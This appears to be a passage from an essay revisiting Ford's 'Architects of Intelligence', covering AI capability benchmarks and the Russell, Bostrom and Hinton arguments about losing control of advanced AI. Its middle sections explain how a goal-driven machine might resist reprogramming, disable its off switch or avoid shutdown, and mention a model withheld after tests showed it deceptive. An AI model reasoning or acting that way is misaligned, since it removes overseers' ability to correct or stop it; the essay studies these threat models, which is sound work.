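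Russell's examples of what AGI should do included laying the table for dinner (p. 48). The written record helps much less with this task. Instructions for laying a table describe where the forks go but not the signals that move a hand, so a robot has to get the lower layers of its plan from another source.

### Cause and effect

Bengio thought that machines failed in unfamiliar settings partly because they did not understand causes (p. 18). Someone who has never been in a car accident can still imagine one and work out what to do. Bostrom similarly said that neural networks found statistical regularities but did not organize the world into objects that affect one another (p. 109). Andrew Ng, who had led AI teams at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, agreed that deep learning lacked causality. But he said this was one of hundreds of things deep learning didn't do, and he did not see it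 holding back valuable projects (p. 194).

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA who developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning, saw the gap as a theoretical limit. He described deep learning as "curve fitting" (p. 366) and said that even infinite data could not show whether A causes B or B causes A (p. 370). This is because the probability of seeing A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and also equals the probability of B times the probability of A given B. Both formulas fit the observations perfectly, but they suggest different answers about what would happen if somebody changed A.

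Pearl distinguished three levels of thinking: seeing, intervening and imagining. Mistakes about causes lead to the wrong intervention. People who thought bad air caused malaria would take a breathing mask to the swamp, when they needed a mosquito net (p. 368). Reinforcement learning involves intervening, but Pearl said it could teach a machine only about actions that had already been tried. It could not, for example, predict the effects of banning cigarettes, because nobody had ever banned them.

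Pearl's mathematical point still holds, but it applies less directly to language models than to the systems he had in mind. A language model's training text includes reports of experiments and the conclusions people drew from them, so the model doesn't have to discover that mosquitoes spread malaria. Pearl allowed that a causal model could come from parents, peers or culture, as long as the learner had the machinery to use it (p. 368). Researchers now disagree about whether language models have that machinery or only imitate the writing of people who do. *Humanity's First Exam* can't settle this, since only 8 of its 544 questions test causal and counterfactual reasoning.

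Systems that can act provide better evidence. The test introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* puts an agent in a small game on a grid of coloured cells, with a few keys to press and no instructions. The agent has to find out what the keys do, what the rules are, and what counts as winning. This is close to "playful manipulation", Pearl's term for how children and scientists learn causes.

### Transfer to new tasks

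Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Ford that one of the company's big milestones was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to a domain that is new to it (p. 175). He said people are amazing at this and computers are "pretty terrible".

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, published the first ARC test in 2019 to measure something very similar. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5 percent. By March 2026, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the leading model scored above 96 percent on the first version of the test and 84.6 percent on a harder second version. The cost of a high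 score had fallen in one year from about $4,500 a puzzle to less than $12.

These scores probably overstate how well the models transfer what they know. The ARC Prize Foundation believes leading models were trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by ARC's code numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

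The designers of the third version tried to make it harder to practice for. Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set, and the score depends on how many moves the system needs compared with people. When the foundation launched this version in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent.

That gap closed within eight months. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the foundation's verified score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the foundation obtained with a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, and Mowshowitz gives 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

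So AI has cleared Hassabis's hurdle, as measured by the test that best fits his description. But the games are set in tiny worlds and most take a person only a few minutes, so a high score doesn't show that a machine could learn an unfamiliar job over several months.

### Symbols, built-in structure and the case for hybrids

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had sold a machine-learning company to Uber, did not expect deep learning alone to close these gaps. He argued partly from how children learn. A child who knows no verb that sounds like "rouge" will still say "rouged", so she must have a rule that applies to any verb (p. 310). He also argued that neural networks rely on similarity to past examples and do badly on unusual cases. For example, a Google captioning system had described a parking sign covered in stickers as a refrigerator full of food and drinks.

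Marcus had listed ten things he thought an AI needed from the start (p. 316). They included symbols that can stand for anything, as *x* does in algebra, and the knowledge that objects move along connected paths. He wanted engineers to combine this older, symbolic kind of AI with deep learning.

Hinton thought supporters of such hybrids were trying to hang on to a view that had lost. He compared them to carmakers who admit that electric motors are good, then use one to inject petrol into the engine (pp. 84–85). He said that symbols may go into a network and come out of it, but the network itself works with patterns of neural activity that are nothing like strings of symbols (p. 78).

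Several others held positions between these two. LeCun said everyone agreed that some structure was needed but disagreed about how much (p. 127). His own image-recognition networks had some built in. Hassabis wanted machines to do what the old symbolic systems had done, but with the new techniques.

Hinton's view of what should go inside the machine has held up better than Marcus's. The Transformer has no built-in notion of a verb or an object. Kelly and colleagues gave their models no calculators, code or other tools, and GPT-6.2 Astra still got about 98 percent of its groups of mathematical and rule-following questions right on every attempt. Some of those questions required manipulating symbols strictly by rule, which Marcus thought networks needed help with. The exercises were short, though, and the results may be different for long ones.

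Hand-built methods stayed competitive for longer than Hinton's analogy suggests. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) described a program that required no training. It explored each game systematically, keeping a map of the states it had reached and deciding which actions to try first. On an early version of the test, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels and came third on the private leaderboard, far ahead of agents built on language models.

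Marcus's supporters can also point out that some of the most impressive results of 2026 involved symbolic software. Proof checkers are purely symbolic, and language models routinely write and run code. Hinton's side can answer that using a proof checker doesn't make a neural network a hybrid system, just as it doesn't make a mathematician one. New results are unlikely to end this dispute, because each side can describe the same system in its own terms. In practice, engineers have reversed the arrangement Hinton ridiculed, so that the network does most of the reasoning and calls on symbolic tools when they are useful.

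### Seeing, and being right every time

Russell and Marcus both raised reliability with Ford when discussing driverless cars. Marcus said that even 99.99 percent accuracy would be far too dangerous in Manhattan (p. 322). Language models now have the same problem, and Kelly and colleagues at Google designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure it.

The researchers wrote questions that looked easy for people but had tripped up at least one leading model, and kept those that at least three out of four human testers got right. Each question has three close variants, which makes 136 groups of four. They asked 18 models every question six times, then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of sixteen correct answers in a row.

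The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try and averaged 86 percent on the sixteen-in-a-row measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors must be concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong repeatedly. If its mistakes were random, its single-try score of 97.8 percent would give it a 70 percent chance of sixteen correct answers in a row, but it scored 92.4 percent. For the 18 models together, about half of the shortfall came from questions they never got right and half from questions they sometimes got right.

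These results don't show that people are more reliable than models. Individual testers got only 90.8 percent of the original questions right, a lower share than the best models got on the full set, and they weren't asked each question sixteen times. But models and people did fail at different things. On the larger pool of draft questions, people did worst at mathematics and best at vision, and models did the reverse.

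About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Longer reasoning helps a lot with mathematics but little with visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical questions and by 3 on visual ones.

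These are roughly the skills LeCun said babies pick up by watching. He gave Ford the example of learning that an object hidden behind another is still there. Sixteen percent of the mistakes models made on Kelly and colleagues' questions involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring.

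## Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom: the argument that advanced AI could escape control

Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom both expected researchers to find the missing pieces of AGI eventually, and they gave Ford the book's fullest account of what could go wrong afterwards. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2006 to study technologies that could transform or end human civilization. Russell had spent his career making machines more capable and had co-written the leading AI textbook. They largely agreed about the danger in 2018, but have since reached very different conclusions about how fast AI development should proceed.

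### A competent machine with the wrong goal

People can misuse any technology. Bostrom told Ford that a very advanced AI might also "misuse itself" (p. 98). His argument has four steps:

1. Engineers build a system that picks whatever actions best achieve its objective.
2. That objective differs from what people want, either because the engineers specified it badly or because an unintended one emerged.
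3. The system becomes far better than people at achieving objectives.
4. Wherever its objective conflicts with what people want, the system gets its way.

The machine doesn't have to hate anyone or become conscious for this to happen. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that runs a paperclip factory (pp. 98–99). At first it is dumb, but the factory runs better as it gets smarter, so the delighted owner keeps improving it. Eventually it is smart enough to find ways to make far more paperclips than any factory could, such as taking control away from people and turning the planet into paperclips. Bostrom called this a cartoon example, but he thought almost any other goal would end the same way if a powerful enough system truly maximized it, because people and the things they care about would be in the way. In the example, the AI serves its owner well before it becomes dangerous, so years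 of good results wouldn't show that its goal was safe.

A superintelligent paperclip maker would know that people objected to its actions, but its objective would give their objections no weight. Ford's summary of it as a machine that ignores common sense makes the problem sound like stupidity. Russell's example of a household robot that cooks the family cat (p. 66) does involve missing knowledge, because the robot doesn't know that a cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. Today's language models can recognize this, so progress since 2018 has helped a great deal with that kind of mistake, but much less with objectives that disregard what people want.

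The most doubtful step is the assumption that an advanced AI would maximize anything. A system that made a reasonable number of paperclips and stopped would be harmless. Bostrom said that humans "are a mess", with no single goal behind everything they do (p. 100), and a machine trained on human writing might be similarly messy. In Bostrom's argument as stated, the machine takes control only because control is useful for making paperclips, so Yann LeCun's objection that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate doesn't address it.

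### Why the machine would keep its goal

Ford asked why a superintelligence couldn't just decide to want something else, as people do all the time (p. 99). Bostrom replied that it could, but that it would have to use its present goals to make the choice. If the paperclip machine considered rewriting itself to value staples, it would predict that the change would lead to few paperclips. Because it still valued paperclips, it would leave its goal alone. Bostrom expected a sufficiently capable system to also develop technology to protect its goals from corruption.

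If the factory owner notices the problem and tries to correct the AI by reprogramming its goal, the AI can predict that fewer paperclips will be made, so it has a reason to stop the owner.

Bostrom allowed for exceptions. A machine at roughly human level might not understand its own workings well enough to change itself safely, and an upgrade meant to improve its thinking might accidentally change its goals (p. 100). While a machine is at this level, people could still correct it, but a safe goal could also turn into a dangerous one.

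### Russell and the gorillas

Russell made the same case with fewer assumptions about goals. He told Ford that apes beat people at some kinds of short-term memory, but people make better decisions in the real world, so the future of gorillas and chimpanzees is entirely in human hands (p. 49). He argued that intelligence gives power over the world, and that something more intelligent than people would have more power than they do. He described the problem as how to build things more powerful than people and make sure that they "never, ever, have any power" (p. 62).

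Russell had first put this to a wide audience in 2014, in an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article was ostensibly a review of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays an AI professor. Russell had watched it during a stopover in Boston. He was amused to see his own Berkeley department on the screen, then shrank in his seat when an anti-AI terrorist shot the professor (p. 61).

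The gorilla comparison shows that a less intelligent species can lose control without anyone meaning it harm. It is less useful as a prediction, because gorillas did not design humans. People can decide what kind of machine to build, and Russell's remedy depends on that difference.

### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell thought the field had made "a slight mistake" in its definition of AI (p. 63). Intelligence in people means acting to achieve one's own objectives, and researchers had applied the same idea to machines, where it did not fit. They built optimizers, gave them objectives and set them running. This worked while the machines were weak and confined to simulated chessboards. Russell cited the "flash crash" as a warning of what could happen in the real world. Interacting trading algorithms had wiped more than a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes (p. 64).

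Russell illustrated the danger with a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee (p. 65). If the robot works out that it can't fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off, it will disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct.

Russell proposed building machines to help people achieve their objectives, without telling the machines exactly what those objectives are. Such a robot still fetches the coffee, but it knows that people care about many other things and that it doesn't know what they all are. If someone reaches for its off switch, the robot treats this as evidence that it was about to do something they wouldn't like. Since it is designed to avoid that, it has a reason to let them switch it off.

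### The mathematics of the off switch

Russell had already helped turn this idea into a mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a machine whose only aim is to benefit a human is considering an action. She knows what the action would be worth to her, but the machine has only probabilities. It can act at once, bypassing her control; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the action and wait, leaving her free to press the off switch.

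Suppose the machine estimates an 80 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20.

| Machine's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action exactly when it would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. An earlier attempt at the problem had at best made a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

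Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She then sometimes blocks a good action, which lowers the average payoff by 8*e*, and sometimes allows a bad one, which lowers it by 4*e*. Waiting is now worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below one third. If she presses the switch at random, *e* is one half and waiting is worth only 2. The machine then does better to ignore her, because her decision carries no information about whether the action is good.

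The machine also tolerates less human error as it grows more confident. If it thinks the action is 98 percent likely to be good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so it defers only if the person's error rate, *e*, is below about 4 percent. A machine completely certain that the action is good will override anybody who might be wrong. Russell described this to Ford as a margin of safety that disappears when the machine believes it knows the true objective (p. 65).

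A fixed error rate is crude because people are less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore set the probability that the human allows an action worth *U* at 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. With *β* at 5, the human in the example blocks the good action about 12 percent of the time and allows the harmful one about 2 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7, which is still much more than acting is worth.

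They also derived a formula for a machine whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

*σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*

where *S* measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty in the machine and good judgment in the human favour waiting. A strong opinion in the machine, together with a human who often overrules it, favours going ahead. Sometimes going ahead is the right answer. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone knows quite well what it should do, and the child does not, so a big red off switch would be a terrible idea.

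A machine made as uncertain as possible can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the team's calculations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it easier to correct but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to Russell's remedy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a serious limitation of their game, which is that the machine can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out whether the action was good, and then decide for itself. In the example above, this would earn it 8, the same as deferring to a perfect human and more than deferring to a fallible one.

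A related objection, the "problem of fully updated deference", comes from Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, their instructions give it no new information, and it no longer has a reason to defer to them. A supporter of Russell's approach can reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. But that depends on the machine having started with the right assumptions about human preferences and behaviour. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey gave examples in which a programming error in those assumptions removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command, so the machine may not shut down when it needs correcting.

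The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Russell helped test this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which gives the machine private information. If the machine has checked that an action is worth +10, but the human can't see the check and would press the switch, then waiting is worth 0 and acting is worth 10. Even a machine that exists only to help a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two exchange limited messages doesn't reliably fix this, and in some cases makes the machine defer less. This is troubling because a superintelligence would know much that people don't.

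Some of the other simplifications matter less. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the particular formula for human error, which it calls typically unrealistic. It works out the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics.

The harder problem is putting this into practice. A machine in the game holds explicit probabilities about what a person wants, but engineers don't build large language models that way. They train a network on text, ratings and tasks, and whatever goals it ends up with are spread across its connections, so nobody can simply set how uncertain it should be about what people want. Russell told Ford that machines designed his way could be "provably beneficial", but added that the proof applied to a simplified mathematical framework (p. 65). The proof shows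 that a machine can both try to help people and accept correction, but engineers still have no method for building one that does.

### No date, and a charge of denial

Russell refused to give Ford a year for AGI because he thought it needed breakthroughs that had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines (p. 53). Instead, he told a story from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford gave a speech expressing the consensus that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning, was annoyed by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction about 16 hours after Rutherford spoke, by Russell's count.

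When Ford pressed him, Russell said he expected AGI within his children's lifetime, and joked that life-extension technology might lengthen that considerably. His story about nuclear energy is good evidence that experts can be wrong when they say something will never happen. It is weaker evidence about how soon a working machine will follow, since physicists needed another nine years to build a reactor that sustained a chain reaction. Russell's caution about dates for AI has held up better than his reason for it, because bigger datasets and faster machines turned out to matter enormously.

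Russell was much less cautious when discussing his colleagues. He said he had collected 25 to 30 arguments for ignoring the risk, and that all of them "simply do not make any sense" (p. 62). His example was the argument that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. He compared this to saying that you can easily beat AlphaZero at Go by just putting the pieces in the right places. He suspected that some AI researchers felt threatened and looked for reasons not to think about the risk. Others, he said, now claimed that human-level AI would never arrive, after the field had spent 60 years proving philosophers wrong about what machines could do.

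Russell is right about the off switch, at least for a machine that can foresee being switched off and act to prevent it. His psychological explanation for why researchers dismiss the risk is weaker. People can hold a correct view for defensive reasons, and researchers who work on the risk have motives too. Some optimists also weren't in denial. Demis Hassabis, for example, took the problem seriously but was more hopeful about solving it.

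Russell also thought the market would help make AI safe, because nobody would buy a robot if one cooked a cat (p. 66). He told Ford that uncontrollable AI is bad AI, just as a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. But he worried that somebody might choose to skip the safety work, and that society might hand so many decisions to obedient machines that it forgot how to run itself (pp. 67–68). An off switch wouldn't prevent that dependence, because nobody would want to press it.

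### Bostrom's patience in 2018

Bostrom did much to make superintelligence a respectable subject, but he told Ford that he didn't want presidential candidates discussing it. He thought it was "still a bit too early" for governments to get involved, because nobody knew what they could usefully do, and he saw no need for regulations aimed at superintelligence (p. 102). He feared that alarm would set off an arms race and drown out the people calling for caution. He advised using the time for research. He was already working with two Oxford colleagues on what to ask of governments later. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) derived criteria for judging policies from the unusual features of such a machine.

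This was reasonable if there was plenty of time, but Bostrom already had evidence that there might not be. In 2014 he had written that, at the recent rate of progress, a computer would become a Go champion in about a decade. Ford reminded him that it happened in two years (p. 108).

Bostrom believed more firmly that whoever developed the first superintelligence should be able to pause for six months, or maybe a couple of years, to check the system and add safeguards before slowly increasing its abilities (pp. 113–114). In a tight race, anyone who paused would fall behind, and the winner would be "whoever squanders the least effort on safety". He thought competitors would race less hard if they all expected to share the benefits whoever won. He also considered it only fair that everybody should share them, since everybody would bear part of the risk.

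Bostrom also raised the danger that people could harm machines (p. 111). Researchers must anaesthetize a mouse before operating on it, because they think it can suffer. If a machine had a mouse's range of behaviour and complexity of thought, he said, people shouldn't dismiss the possibility that it could suffer too. Even a chance that it was conscious might oblige them to take easy steps for its welfare. He admitted that this still sounded like one of those "crazy topics" for philosophers, but he wanted it to become a matter of ordinary public debate.

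### Russell's turn to regulation

Russell developed his remedy in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. He argued that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour.

After ChatGPT appeared, Russell put more effort into slowing the development of AI systems that didn't follow the design he had proposed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that the country needed an AI regulator, and that companies should have to recall systems that broke its rules.

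On October 22, 2025, Russell went further and signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio, whom Ford also interviewed, signed it too, as did Wilczek. The institute is a nonprofit whose president is Tegmark, Russell's co-author from 2014. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures within the month, and the institute has since counted more than 134,000.

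Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." Russell calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers give it a significant chance of causing human extinction. This understates what he signed. The text uses the word "prohibition", and the second condition could keep it in force even after scientists agreed that the technology was safe. It is also unclear how much the prohibition would cover. The preamble describes AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but Hardin's press release says "most", which would include weaker systems.

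In 2018 Russell called himself reasonably optimistic about the control problem (p. 67). He sounds less optimistic in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, an interview from the autumn of 2026 whose headline attributes that opinion to him. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said. The decision fits his old prediction that companies would have their own reasons not to sell machines they couldn't control. It also depended on the tests, because a company can't withhold a model for deception it hasn't detected.

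### Bostrom's case for going faster

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising for years, and Bostrom left the university. A few weeks earlier he had published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with their lives if superintelligence went well and machines could do everything better.

Bostrom's later policy work gives governments a much bigger role than he wanted in 2018. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI and that people and governments worldwide be free to buy shares in them. The host government would set the safety rules and could block products or halt development of more advanced models until they met its standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the companies or force foreigners to sell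 their shares.

Bostrom's main reason is that property law already exists and works, while a new international body might take too long to set up. Foreign rivals with a stake in the leading company would also have less reason to race against it, an idea close to the benefit-sharing he had described to Ford. He also claims the plan is fairer than it looks. Even if every American had an equal stake in a nationalized US project, about 96 percent of the world's population would have none. On the Gini scale, where 1 means one person owns everything, he puts that arrangement at about 0.96 and world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

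By that measure the plan is only slightly less unequal than the one he rejects, and the poorest people would still own almost nothing. Bostrom doesn't choose between a single company and several. If there were several, the race he warned about in 2018 would continue. He describes the proposal as "basically the status quo" and says he put it forward for comparison, not out of strong conviction.

His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew a stronger reaction. In it, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, which he says Russell and others have made. He instead compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

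His simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds when *x* is below 97 percent. The threshold is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

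The calculation also treats the choice as now or never. Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk of human extinction. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under his basic formula, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk starts at 5 percent, wait about eight months if it starts at 20 percent, and wait about nine years if it starts at 50 percent. In both cases of waiting, the launch comes while the risk is still about 19 percent. By then, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, roughly what people would lose by spending another year exposed to ordinary causes of death.

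More elaborate versions, which allow for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, usually recommend somewhat longer waits. Bostrom also assumes that safety research will speed up once engineers have the finished system to study. He therefore often recommends going quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He described the late pause to Ford in 2018, but the argument for reaching AGI quickly is new.

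Bostrom is wary of the kind of prohibition that Russell signed on to. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, including secret military projects, a permanent ban, and a pause so early that people lose patience before a useful one. He is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to slow down and be careful, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, which would barely cover the shortest pause he recommended in 2018.

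Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label is only partly fair, since Bostrom wants to slow down at the most dangerous stage and says that his models don't by themselves support any policy. But in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to speed up and reach AGI sooner than the world otherwise would.

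The result also depends on leaving out future generations, whom Bostrom put first in a 2003 paper. He showed there that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made human extinction less likely, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. In the new paper, he sets aside that perspective, along with the digital minds he had asked Ford's readers to take seriously. He writes in a preface to an online version that he had planned to include an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

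## Geoffrey Hinton: from other threats being much bigger to warning about AI

In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton was much less worried about AI than Russell and Bostrom. He told Ford that people should worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses, "not ultra-intelligent systems" (*Architects of Intelligence*, p. 89). Five years later he left Google so that he could warn the public about those systems. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, Alpañés (2026) calls Hinton's change of mind a turning point for the industry.

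Hinton was used to disagreeing with the people around him. As a graduate student at Edinburgh in the 1970s, he kept refusing to give up neural networks, although his adviser had lost faith in them and most of the field thought they were nonsense (p. 83). In 2018, by then a vice president at Google, he advised young researchers to follow their intuition if they thought everyone else was doing something wrong, though he warned they would quite likely be mistaken (p. 92).

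### What he expected in 2018

Hinton rejected the idea of a single machine that gets steadily better at everything, so Ford's usual question about AGI didn't suit him. He expected neural networks to overtake people at some tasks, such as interpreting medical images, while remaining much worse at reasoning about those images (p. 87). He thought general reasoning would take "quite a long time".

Ford then asked about a two-hour Turing test, in which a machine would have to hold a wide-ranging conversation as well as a person could. Hinton saw "a reasonable amount of probability" that a machine would pass in 10 to 100 years, or between 2028 and 2118, but only a very small chance that one would before the end of the next decade. He gave no numerical probabilities, so his answer can't be converted into a year by which he thought there was a 50 percent chance of success.

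In the same answer, he said there was a "big probability" that something else would wipe out humanity within the next hundred years. He named two existential threats that he considered much bigger than AI: global nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student in a molecular biology lab making a virus that is extremely contagious and lethal and has a very long incubation time.

Hinton was not optimistic about the future in 2018, and he never told Ford that a superintelligence would be safe. He seems to have ranked AI low largely because he thought it was so far off that something else might kill everyone first. Someone who thinks this way can come to see AI as the biggest threat just by deciding that it is coming soon.

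He was more concerned about what people would do with AI. He wanted the international community to treat weapons that kill without a person in the loop the way it treats chemical weapons (p. 90). He didn't expect a moratorium on research, since there had never been one on nerve agents, but international mechanisms had kept them from being widely used. He also worried about the manipulation of voters. When Ford asked about regulation, Hinton said he wanted "lots" of it, but that he was no expert and had little to offer (p. 91).

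On jobs, Hinton blamed social systems rather than technology. Higher productivity should be good for everyone, he said, unless society gives all the gains to the richest 1 percent and treats everybody else "like dirt" (p. 90). He supported a basic income, and said Canada's higher taxes were one reason he had moved there.

AI advanced faster than Hinton forecast. ChatGPT arrived four years after the interview, and within eight years AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He was roughly right about the order, since machines became fluent in conversation before they became good at reasoning.

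### Leaving Google

Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023. AIwire (2023) reported that he wanted more freedom to warn about AI, and quoted him as saying "These things are getting smarter than us." There is little sign that he was holding back in 2018, when he was a Google executive. He called for heavy regulation while he had the job, and he has since described a real change in how soon he expects trouble.

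He also came to regret some of his work. When people asked why he worked on AI, he used to repeat a remark by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. Alpañés reports that he no longer says this. In November 2026 he went further, and TechRadar used his remark as a headline: *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it*.

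On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Hinton's name was first among the signatures. He had told Ford that pandemics and nuclear war were much bigger dangers than AI.

At least five of Ford's 23 interviewees signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Manyika and Russell are all among its first fifty names, as are Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, whom Ford had not interviewed. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted. No leaders of Meta, where LeCun worked, signed either, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

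The signatures show that concern about extinction had spread to the heads of the leading laboratories, but not how likely the signers thought extinction was. The sentence they signed gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the risk at 1 percent or at 50 percent could sign it equally readily.

### How copies of a network pool what they learn

Hinton's own reason for alarm begins with a comparison between computers and brains. In the abstract of his MIT talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) calls digital computation "immortal". Any computer that can run the software can run exactly the same network, so the network survives when a machine breaks. A brain's knowledge depends on that particular brain, so it is lost when the brain dies.

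Being able to run the same network on many machines also makes it possible to learn in parallel:

1. Engineers make *n* copies of a network, all with the same connection strengths, or weights.
2. Each copy studies different data.
3. Each copy works out how it would like to change its weights to take account of what it has seen. Call these changes *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *dₙ*.
4. The copies average their proposed changes, and every copy adds (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*)/*n* to its weights.
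5. The copies are now identical again, and each has learned from all the data.

Averaging works because the copies start out identical, so each connection has the same role in every copy. Averaging after every small step gives the same result as training one network on all the data, in a fraction of the time.

Two people can't do this because their brains are wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in the other's head. A teacher has to show a student how to respond to examples, and the student gradually learns to respond the same way. Hinton calls this "slow and painful".

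In a clip published as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits of information when they average their weights. An English sentence of a hundred letters carries only about a hundred bits, based on Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter. A trillion bits is therefore equivalent to ten billion sentences. Reading one every five seconds, without sleeping, would take almost 1,600 years.

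This exaggerates the advantage, because many of the changes in any one update are tiny or redundant. But even if only one bit in a thousand were useful, the exchange would convey more information than a year and a half of nonstop reading.

Hinton concludes that this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Pooling explains well how much they know, but it doesn't make them efficient learners. Networks generally need far more examples than people do, and pooling lets them get through those examples quickly. Most of it happens during training. Companies usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so millions of copies talking to customers don't automatically share what they learn that day.

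### What was already in the 2018 interview

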